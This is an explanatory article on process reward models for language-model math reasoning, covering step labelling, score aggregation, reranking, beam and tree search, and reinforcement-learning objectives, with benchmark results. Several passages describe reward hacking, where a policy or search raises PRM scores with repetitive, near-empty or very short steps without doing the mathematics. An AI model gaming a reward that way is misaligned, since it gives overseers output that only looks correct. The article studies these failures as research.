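# Process reward models: scoring steps for search and for reinforcement learning

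## What is a process reward model, and what are its two uses?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's reasoning. It takes a problem and the solution so far, and gives the newest step a number, usually between 0 and 1. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where a language model writes out a solution line by line and ends with an answer that a program can check. The scores have two uses. They can help choose among a language model's outputs without changing the model, or they can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce better-rewarded outputs more often.

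An early method of step-level supervision labelled steps automatically by matching the results of intermediate calculations. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison between feedback on each reasoning step and feedback on the final answer alone. The researchers collected human judgments of the steps and treated the language model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for picking an action in a given situation. Here the situation is the problem plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step.

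What counts as a step is a matter of convention, and the convention determines how many scores a solution gets. Usually a program splits the text at line breaks or blank lines, or the developer trains the policy to put a marker between steps. A partial solution consists of the steps written so far.

Two other kinds of reward often come up alongside PRMs. An outcome reward model (ORM) is also a learned model, but it scores a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. A verifiable reward uses a rule or program instead of a learned model, either to compare the answer with an answer key or to run code against its tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a verifiable reward needs a problem with a known answer or specification, and that it typically arrives only at the end, without showing where the reasoning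 went wrong. A learned model can score new problems that have no key, but it is sometimes wrong.

### Where step labels come from

A PRM usually starts out as an ordinary language model. A common conversion replaces the part that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) with a part that outputs a single number at the end of each step. Training then needs solutions whose steps carry labels, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and it adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss

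$$-\sum_k \left[\, y_k \log r_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-r_k) \,\right]$$

where $y_k$ is the label of step $k$ and $r_k$ is the model's score for it. A model minimises this loss by giving each step a score equal to the share of 1s among steps like it. That is why one can read a PRM score as a probability. It is the probability of whatever the labels record, and that depends on who or what did the labelling.

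Human annotators are the most direct source of step labels. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a solution from the policy, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before that one was labeled "correct", and the rest "incorrect". *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) added a neutral label for steps that are correct but make no progress. Human labels are expensive because the annotator has to follow the mathematics.

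Monte Carlo rollouts label steps using an answer key instead of a human annotator. A rollout is one random continuation of a partial solution to its end. To label a step, a language model (the "completer") finishes the solution from that step several times, and a program counts how many of the final answers match the key. A soft label is the fraction that match. A hard label is 1 if any match and 0 if none do. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train a PRM without human annotation. The method takes a lot of computation, since with eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs eighty extra completions.

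The labels are also noisy because they reflect the completer's abilities as well as the step's quality. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step, or make a mistake in a solution that was correct so far.

The third source is a judge model, a general-purpose language model prompted to check each step. It needs no answer key, but the labels will miss whatever errors it misses. Zhang and colleagues also combined a judge with rollouts, keeping a solution for training only if both methods put the first error at the same step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant without the written verdict. It inserts a marker for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and uses the probability a language model assigns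 to that marker, so training needs neither human labels nor known answers.

### Two meanings of a score

Researchers use the name PRM both for models that estimate whether a step contains an error (a step-correctness score) and for models that estimate how likely a partial solution is to end in a right answer (a success-probability score). Zhang and colleagues would reserve "PRM" for the first kind and call the second a value model, but this usage has not become common.

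An accurate step-correctness score and an accurate success-probability score can differ for the same step. Suppose a policy is asked for the remainder when $2^{100}$ is divided by 7. (The answer is 2, because $2^3$ leaves a remainder of 1 and 100 is three times 33 plus 1.) Its first step is "$2^{100}$ is an even number," which is true but doesn't help with division by 7. An accurate step-correctness score is close to 1. If the policy gets the right answer in three out of ten continuations from this point, the same rate as without the step, an accurate success-probability score is 0.3.

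A step can also be wrong while the chance of success remains high, for example when the policy makes an arithmetic error that it nearly always corrects on the next line.

A success probability also depends on which model finishes the solution. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the scores of its rollout-trained PRM as estimates of the future reward the base model would get by continuing the solution itself. The true value of the same partial solution is higher if a stronger model continues it, but whether a step contains an error does not depend on the model that continues from it.

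Human and judge labels mostly lead to step-correctness scores, and soft rollout labels to success-probability scores, but some labels mix the two meanings. The remark about even numbers would get a 1 under hard rollout labels, because only one rollout has to succeed, so a PRM trained on such labels estimates something like whether the answer can still be reached. Uesato and colleagues also mix the meanings, since their instruction counts a dead end as a mistake even if every statement in it is true.

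A success-probability PRM and an ORM can be very similar. Developers often train an ORM to predict the final outcome from every position in a solution, then use only its last prediction. The earlier predictions are success-probability scores, and the model learns to make them without step labels.

### Selection: the policy stays fixed

Snell and colleagues describe this use in terms of a proposer, which supplies candidate text, and a verifier, which scores it. The policy is the proposer, and its parameters do not change. The PRM is the verifier, and it only affects which of the policy's outputs the user sees.

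In best-of-N, the policy writes N full solutions independently, the PRM scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The usual baseline is majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer and needs no reward model. Weighted voting combines the two methods by adding up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

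Beam search uses the PRM's scores before the solutions are complete. The policy might propose sixteen first steps, and the system keeps the four with the best scores. The policy then writes four continuations of each, the PRM scores the sixteen new partial solutions, and the system again keeps four, repeating until the solutions are complete. This avoids spending computation on finishing solutions that started badly. However, the system never returns to a discarded branch, so one mistaken low score can eliminate a good approach.

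Monte Carlo tree search can return to partial solutions it had set aside, because it stores them as a tree. In each cycle, the search follows a path down from the root, preferring branches with high values or few visits. It adds one or more steps at the end of that path, evaluates them with a PRM score or with rollouts, and updates the values of all the steps that led there. A branch that looked poor at first still gets occasional visits, so its value can recover. This takes many more evaluations, so Liu and colleagues recommend simple pruning where speed matters and backtracking for complex tasks in which errors have serious consequences.

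To compare finished solutions, the system has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. This is called aggregation, and the choice of rule can change which solution ranks first. In an invented example, solution A has ten steps that each score 0.95, and solution B has three steps that score 0.90, 0.90 and 0.97.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |
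| Product | 0.60 | 0.79 | B |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.97 | B |
| Sum | 9.50 | 2.77 | A |

The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. Gadetsky and colleagues use the same reasoning to locate mistakes. The probability that the first error falls at step $j$ is the product of the scores before $j$, times one minus the score of $j$. Longer solutions multiply more numbers below 1, so the product is slightly biased against them, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledged. The sum is biased towards longer solutions, and much more strongly. Selection methods mostly use the minimum, the product or the last score, but reinforcement learning adds rewards up, so the sum is the relevant rule there.

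Which rule makes sense depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues argue that the product and the minimum suit step-correctness scores. Success probabilities are different, because the estimates at successive steps are all forecasts of the same event. Multiplying them counts that event many times over, and the minimum may pick out a difficult moment that the solution later got past. The last score already takes in the whole solution, so they recommend it for PRMs with rollout labels. (The labels of Uesato and colleagues are a special case. They record whether all the steps so far are right, so the last score covers the whole solution even though the scores are about correctness.)

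### Training: the scores change the policy

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes inference with rewards, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged, from training with rewards, which uses the scores to update them. Expert iteration falls between the two because it updates the policy but uses the scores only to select the text the policy learns to imitate. Uesato and colleagues used it for all their reinforcement learning. In their PRM version, the policy generated 96 candidates for each step, and the system kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The policy was then trained to imitate the resulting solutions, and the cycle repeated.

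More often the scores enter the calculation directly, through a policy-gradient method. The policy writes a batch of solutions and each receives rewards. The algorithm then nudges the parameters so that choices which turned out better than expected become more probable in the same context, and choices which turned out worse become less so. In symbols, each token pushes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

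$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token}_t \mid \text{context})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the policy and $A_t$ is the advantage, a measure of how much better than some baseline things went. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. The method never supplies a better token. It can only shift weight among things the policy happened to write, so a good idea that never turns up in a sample gets no direct encouragement.

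The advantage is computed from the return, which is the total reward from a step onward. If a solution has $K$ steps with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the return at step $k$ is, in the simplest case, $r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_K$. With only a verifiable reward, every term except the last is zero, so all the steps of a correct solution have the same return, including the useless ones. Step scores are meant to fix this by rewarding individual steps according to their quality.

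Subtracting a baseline from the return gives the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy, trains a second model to predict the expected return and uses that prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't need the second model because it samples a group of solutions to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline.

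Suppose one of four solutions is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the differences are +0.75 for the right solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO's standard form then divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, which gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. If all four solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. Step scores can still differ within such a group. To use them, GRPO subtracts the mean of all step rewards in the group from each step reward and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps in the solution.

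The last ingredient is a penalty for drifting. Training keeps a frozen reference model, typically a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and charges the policy for assigning probabilities that differ from the reference's. The measure is the KL divergence: the average, over solutions from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, put the pieces together in one objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

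$$\mathbb{E}\left[\; \alpha \sum_{k} r(q, p^{(k)}) \;+\; \text{Correct}(q,s) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)} \;\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s$ is a full solution from the policy and $p^{(k)}$ is its first $k$ steps. The formula multiplies the summed step rewards by a coefficient $\alpha$, adds answer correctness and subtracts the KL penalty. Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves ordinary training on a verifiable reward.

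As a made-up example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.05, and a correct solution has five steps that score 0.9 each. The step rewards contribute 0.45 and correctness contributes 1. If the policy now gives this solution about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, the log ratio is 2 nats and the penalty is 0.1, for a total of 1.35. If the final answer were wrong and nothing else changed, the total would be 0.35.

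Everything in this objective except the KL penalty is a proxy for good solutions. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the task. It can happen even with a verifiable reward, since a solution with two errors that cancel out reaches the right number and gets full marks. A PRM is easier to hack because its scores are estimates learned from a limited set of labelled steps, and policy-gradient training makes high-scoring text more probable whether or not the score is accurate. The KL penalty slows reward hacking, but it also slows real improvement, because it penalizes a shift toward sounder reasoning as much as an equally large shift toward phrases that the PRM overrates.

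## How much do process scores improve reranking and search?

Reranking means choosing among finished solutions, and best-of-N is its simplest form. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known early test of a PRM as a reranker. Their policy was a version of GPT-4 that wrote one step per line, and their problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of the policy's solutions, and OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K.

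To choose those solutions, the researchers retrained the PRM several times during data collection, scored new solutions with the latest version, and mostly sent annotators the high-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. Each of these contains at least one step that the PRM had overrated, so labelling it corrects a known mistake. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM replaced the annotators, selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones.

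For the main test, the policy wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, a set now known as MATH-500. The PRM's top choice was right on 78.2% of them. The PRM beat both majority voting and an ORM at every N, and its lead widened as N grew. The ORM did only slightly better than the vote. The researchers then repeated the comparison, with 100 solutions per problem, on recent science and mathematics exams that the policy could not have seen in pretraining:

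| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On a 45-problem exam, one problem is worth 2.2 percentage points, so the scores in individual rows are imprecise. Still, the PRM scored highest in every row, while the ORM scored below majority voting on all three AP exams.

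The ORM and the PRM had different training sets, so they are hard to compare directly. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, which again came from the large PRM. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size.

A good reranker can pick out a correct solution that is too rare to win a vote. In one hand-picked example, the policy solved a trigonometry problem in about 0.1% of its attempts, or roughly two out of 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. But the PRM also gave high scores to some wrong solutions, including one that counted five ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour when there were ten.

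The policy stayed fixed in all of these experiments. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left training it with reinforcement learning to later work, so their 78.2% is evidence only about choosing among solutions.

It also comes from only one pairing of PRM and policy. *Math-Shepherd* found the same widening lead over voting with open LLaMA models, up to 256 candidates, but there a PRM trained on automatic rollout labels beat one trained on PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K containing only GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of a LLaMA model. Snell and colleagues, working with Google's PaLM 2, found that a PRM trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N sampling, so they switched to training on rollouts from their own policy.

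### What a PRM adds to majority voting

A PRM is worth using only if it beats a majority vote. With ordinary open models and small samples, the margin has mostly been modest. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested four policies of 3 to 14 billion parameters with two PRMs and two ORMs, drawing ten solutions per MATH-500 problem. For most policies, best-of-N beat the vote by less than 5 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, it did worse than the vote with all four reward models. The samples contained a right answer far more often than any method picked one, so the scorer limited accuracy, not the policy.

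Does the margin shrink as policies get stronger? Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, give a fairly direct comparison. They sampled eight programs per task from a 7-billion and a 32-billion-parameter version of the same coding model, and selected with a PRM trained on mathematics:

| Benchmark | 7B, vote | 7B, PRM | 32B, vote | 32B, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
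| HumanEval+ | 81.5% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 91.5% |
| MBPP+ | 73.7% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.6% | 22.6% | 28.2% | 30.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 50.7% | 54.2% | 59.4% | 60.1% |

The average gain is 4.7 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger, although HumanEval+ goes the other way.

The fit between PRM and policy seems to matter at least as much as the policy's strength. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) tested best-of-8 on MATH with MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a weak policy that solves only 28.2% of the problems in one attempt. Voting got 32.4%, and the two PRMs got 32.6% and 33.2%. The gain was small because a weak policy seldom writes a right answer for the PRM to find. Lightman and colleagues saw a large gain with GPT-4, a very strong policy for 2023, but they had a PRM built from the same base model and hundreds of candidates to choose from.

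Other results are just as uneven. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), standard PRM selection sometimes did worse than majority voting with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as policies. In *ContextPRM* (2025), a PRM trained for use across subjects, applied with best-of-N, beat majority voting by 6.3 points in fields far from mathematics.

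Problem difficulty explains part of the spread. Li and colleagues sorted problems into five levels by how often the policy solved them, then drew 32 solutions for each problem. Best-of-N did worse than voting on the easy levels and better on the hard ones. To see why, suppose 24 of the 32 solutions reach the right answer. Voting always picks the right answer, but best-of-N fails if one of the eight wrong solutions gets the top score. Now suppose only four are right and ten share the same wrong answer. Voting is sure to fail, but best-of-N succeeds if one of the four right solutions gets the top score.

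Li and colleagues found that as the number of samples grew, the selection switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one, and that this happened more with reward models than with voting. Rare answers caused most of these errors. For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples, while common wrong answers seldom got the top score. Li and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns from a limited range of solutions and scores unusual ones inaccurately. A larger sample contains more unusual solutions, and best-of-N can be misled by a single one that gets an undeserved high score. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's output more varied, also made best-of-N steadily worse, while voting stayed about as accurate until the temperature passed 0.9.

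In the worst case, accuracy peaks and then falls as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a general-purpose reward model rather than a PRM. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With a penalty subtracted from the scores of solutions that were atypical for the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%.

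Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the item most. They prove, under some assumptions about the scores, that as N grows, true quality under best-of-N rises steadily, falls steadily, or changes direction exactly once. Their theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows for steady improvement. For example, the lead of Lightman and colleagues' PRM kept growing as N rose towards 1,860.

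Since the damage comes from rare answers with high scores, one obvious repair is weighted voting, which also counts how often each answer appears. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), two kinds of PRM did worse than majority voting when used alone but beat it when their scores were used to weight the votes. Lightman and colleagues had tried weighted voting earlier and noticed no improvement, perhaps because their PRM was already good enough to be trusted over the vote.

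Li and colleagues built a more elaborate version called CRISP. It adds up the normalised scores of all solutions with the same final answer. If the samples hardly disagree, it stops early and takes the vote. Otherwise, it starts the next round of sampling from the opening steps of the best solutions. On MATH-500, it reached 76% with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 64% for the vote and 61% for best-of-N with the same PRM.

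### Beam search and the size of the budget

Beam search uses the PRM's scores at every step, so both accurate scores and errors have more influence than in best-of-N. Snell and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH using a version of PaLM 2, with budgets of up to 256 complete solutions. They tested one form of beam search that kept a quarter of the candidates at each step and another that varied the fraction kept according to the budget. They also tested lookahead search, in which the policy generates a few more steps before the PRM scores the current one. Looking ahead $k$ steps uses $k+1$ times as much of the budget.

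At small budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search, which uses the most compute per solution, generally did worst at the same budget.

Snell and colleagues think the search was exploiting the PRM. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others were only one or two steps long. Both are plausible ways to get a high score without doing the mathematics, since restating the previous line adds no new errors and a two-step solution has few places for one. Best-of-N can also select such a solution, but only if the policy happens to write it in full. Beam search selects for high-scoring steps repeatedly, so it can assemble a solution that the policy would almost never have written.

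The effect depended heavily on problem difficulty. The researchers split the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy solved each one, as estimated from 2,048 samples.

| Difficulty for the policy | What happened with beam search |
|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 (easiest) | Accuracy fell as the budget grew, while best-of-N showed no such decline |
| Groups 3 and 4 | Consistently better than best-of-N |
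| Group 5 (hardest) | Little progress with any method |

On easy problems, most of the policy's solutions are right and the PRM scores them well enough, so extra search mainly amplifies errors in the PRM's scores. On moderately hard problems, right solutions are scarce, and the PRM's guidance helps the policy reach them. On the hardest problems, search helps little because the policy produces almost no right solutions.

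This suggests choosing the method by difficulty. When Snell and colleagues did so, they nearly matched best-of-N with 64 solutions while using only 16. That comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem they used to estimate difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extends the idea to many policies and PRMs and finds that the best method depends on the policy, the PRM and the difficulty. With the method chosen this way, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500.

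Li and colleagues' results show how much the choice of policy can matter even when the PRM stays the same. These are their accuracies on MATH-500:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 46% | 38% |
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-N | 61% | 62% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71% | 57% |
| CRISP | 76% | 67% |

Search gave Qwen a large gain but Llama none. The PRM was built on a Qwen model, which might explain why it guides Qwen's steps better, but that explanation fits poorly with best-of-N beating the vote for Llama and losing to it for Qwen. Some of Qwen's gain from search may also come from extra computation. In Li and colleagues' measurements on MATH, beam search used 27,012 tokens to best-of-N's 11,550 and took more than four times as long.

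### How pruning errors add up

There is a second way for search to fail, and it doesn't need any strange solutions. Call a partial solution valid if the policy can still reach the right answer from it. Once beam search has pruned every valid partial solution, it can't succeed. Suppose a pruning decision keeps at least one valid path with probability $q$, and a solution takes $T$ decisions. If the decisions are independent, a valid path survives to the end with probability

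$$q^T, \qquad \text{for example} \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

A scorer that gets 95% of its pruning decisions right still loses the correct answer to 40% of problems after ten decisions. After 30 decisions, it keeps the answer to only 21% of them. To keep the answer to 90% of problems over 30 decisions, the accuracy per decision, $q$, has to be about 0.9965.

Repeated sampling, which just draws full solutions independently, has no such ceiling. Say each one is right with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one of $n$ is right is $1 - 0.95^n$, which passes 0.60 at 18 samples and reaches 0.81 at 32. At small $n$ the search is far ahead, and at large $n$ it is behind. (Keeping more paths at each step raises $q$, so the ceiling isn't fixed. And real pruning errors cluster on hard problems. If $q$ is 1 for half the problems and 0.90 for the other half, the average is still 0.95, but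 67% of problems survive ten decisions, and all of the losses fall on the hard half.)

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this crossover in practice. They compared beam search with repeated sampling by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. The scorers were a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data and an outcome value model, which learns from final answers to give success-probability scores for partial solutions. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search began more than 20 points ahead when each method finished one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind. On MATH the reversal was much larger, as these differences in coverage for DeepSeekMath 7B show:

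| MATH difficulty level | PRM search minus sampling, 1 solution | PRM search minus sampling, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 points | −11.6 points |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |

For every solution it finished, the search sampled eight candidates at each step, eight times as much sampling as the other method. Some of its early lead comes from this extra computation, but a lack of computation can't explain why it is behind at 32 solutions.

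The researchers then checked where searches using the outcome value model went wrong, by completing each partial solution several times to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the policy and the dataset, the scorer had at some step ranked every available valid path too low to survive. In the rest, the policy had produced no valid path at some step. The ranking failures became more common as valid paths became scarcer, which is when one would want search to help.

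Drawing more candidates per step while keeping the same number of paths didn't fix this, and sometimes made coverage worse. As with best-of-N, this is probably because having more candidates makes it more likely that a wrong one gets an undeserved high score.

Search also fell further behind on unfamiliar problems. When Yu, Li and Wang left the level 4 problems out of training, the PRM search's deficit on that level grew from 43.8 to 46.1 points, and the outcome value model's grew from 19.3 to 25.8. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) offers a likely reason. Its PRM's scores tracked correctness better on the PRM's two training datasets than on others.

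These results come from two 7-billion-parameter policies, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels weakened their PRM. They did not test larger scorers. Coverage also makes repeated sampling look better than it is, because someone still has to pick the right solution out of the 32. But coverage is all that matters when a program can check the answers. A proof checker or a set of tests will find even a single right solution, so discarding that solution early can only hurt the results.

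*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Using an ORM to choose among finished samples beat PRM-guided generation by 9.85 points on MATH500. The PRM-guided method kept only its top-scoring candidate at each stage, so the gap reflects both the quality of the PRM's scores and how heavily the method pruned candidates.

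### Softer pruning and backtracking

A search can rely less on an unreliable scorer. Yu, Li and Wang tried replacing strict ranking with random selection that favors higher-scoring paths but gives low-scoring ones a chance to survive. Pruning then kept a valid path 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often, with the largest gains on the unfamiliar problems. They also tried finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result. Using that score alone worked better than combining it with the partial solution's score, which suggests the latter was of little use.

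Backtracking goes further, because it lets the search undo a choice after seeing where it leads. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the clearest theory of why this should help. They start from a method that never goes back. It picks each next token with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times \hat V(\text{text so far, plus token}),$$

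where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy's own probability and $\hat V$ is the scorer's estimate of the expected final reward. With a perfect scorer, this produces exactly the right mix of outputs. With a slightly wrong one, the errors can build up.

Their example uses an alphabet of three letters, a, b and c, and the task is to write a string without any c. All such strings are equally good. Now let the scorer overrate every string that ends in a by 10%. At each position the method chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, instead of 0.5. Over 100 letters that is barely noticeable: about 52 a's where there should be 50, well within normal variation. Over 10,000 letters it is about 5,238 instead of 5,000, and a correct sampler would almost never produce a string like that. Each score is off by at most 10%, yet the overall output ends up almost entirely different from what it should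 be. (Every string still satisfies the rule, so what suffers here is the mix of outputs and not their correctness.)

In a second example, the scorer is accurate but one step late. Its score for a partial solution ignores the newest token, so it can't help choose that token. The score at the next step shows whether the choice was good, but a method that never backtracks can't use that information.

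The remedy, called VGB, is a random walk on the tree of partial solutions. Half the time, the walk stays put. Otherwise it either moves to one of the possible continuations, with the weights given above, or removes the last token, with a weight equal to the score of the current text. This rule for going back makes the scorer's errors cancel. If the scorer rates a partial solution twice as high as it should, the walk is more likely both to enter it and to back out of it. In the long run, errors at intermediate steps don't affect which finished solutions the walk visits, as long as the scores of the finished solutions are exact.

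Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this works when every intermediate score is within a constant factor of the true value, such as a factor of two, and a reliable check exists for the final answer. Longer texts don't make the result worse, but they take many more moves. The number of moves grows roughly with the cube of the length in the basic version and with the square in an improved one, whereas a method that never goes back needs a number of steps proportional to the length. If no exact final check is available, VGB still avoids the build-up of errors, but it no longer converges on the ideal mix.

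The experiments are small and include balanced strings of brackets and test cases for a Python function, written by a model with half a billion parameters. On the bracket task, no setting of either rival method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. On the Python task, where both methods produced only valid test cases, VGB came closer to the right spread of lengths, and the other differences were slight. The gains mostly came with extra computation. These results are not proof that backtracking overcomes a PRM's weaknesses on competition mathematics.

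Results from mathematics offer some indirect support, however. Monte Carlo tree search also keeps alternative paths available, and Chen and colleagues found it more accurate than beam search, best-of-N and voting when the budget was large. When time was short, best-of-N did best because it is simple and fast. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), recommends tree search mainly for tasks whose final answer can be checked reliably, such as mathematics with known numerical results and programming with tests. It cites gains of 10% to 40% in such domains, but over a single greedy answer, a much weaker baseline than a vote.

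### Models that already reason at length

Most of the policies above write short solutions, but reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generate long reasoning before they answer, in which they try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. In Li and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9,626 tokens per problem, compared with 1,855 for the ordinary chat version.

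Longer reasoning requires many more pruning decisions. Even if each decision keeps a valid path 99% of the time, only 37% of problems still have one after a hundred decisions. But a wrong step also does less harm in longer reasoning, because the model may well correct it, so more of the partial solutions are valid to begin with.

It also makes the choice between step-correctness and success-probability scores matter more. If a model makes an algebra mistake in step 12 and corrects it in step 15, a low step-correctness score for step 12 can give a correct solution a low overall score under the minimum rule. PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first mistake, so a PRM trained on their labels has no examples of recovery. Success-probability scores avoid this problem in principle.

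*Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes a PRM trained for this kind of self-correcting reasoning. Choosing among 64 solutions on MATH500, it reached 81.6%, 3.8 points above the next-best PRM, and it was also the best at guiding the choice of individual steps. Some older PRMs tended to accept wrong steps, and others tended to reject right ones. PRMs made for short solutions therefore leave room for improvement on reflective ones. The results don't show how much a PRM adds to a simple vote among long solutions, which matters to someone running a reasoning model.

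More of the evidence compares search with an external scorer on an ordinary model against a model that has learned to reason at length. Li and colleagues compared the two using models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500, the R1-trained model scored 88% and the search method, CRISP, scored 79%. CRISP did better on commonsense questions, with 72% to 65%, and on logic questions, with 59% to 50%. They also report far lower token use for CRISP, at 987 per problem on MATH-500, but elsewhere they put its use on MATH at 11,535 tokens, so the smaller number probably counts a single solution path. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* reports more favourable results for search in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model with a carefully chosen search method beat both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on MATH-500 and on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition.

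A method that works for one reasoning model may not work for another. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared ways of spending extra computation on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, including reasoning models, and found that no method was best in all cases. The reasoning models fell into two groups, which differed in how the quality of their reasoning varied with its length and with the difficulty of the problem, and the best method depended on the group. A PRM that favours short solutions, or long ones, could therefore improve one reasoning model's results and worsen another's.

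## What have developers of reasoning models reported about process rewards?

The earliest reports were favourable. In 2023, *Math-Shepherd* used PRMs trained on automatic rollout labels for both purposes: to rerank finished solutions and to supply the reward in PPO. For comparison, the researchers also ran PPO with an ORM. A third method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains the policy to imitate those of its own solutions that reach the right answer. These are the policies' accuracies with a single answer per problem:

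| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with PRM | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The PRM gave the best result in every column. But PPO with the ORM achieved 61% to 67% of the same improvement, so the step scores added only 0.8 to 2.4 points. The researchers also didn't run PPO with a verifiable reward, which now looks like the obvious baseline. They already had an answer key, since their rollout labels depend on one.

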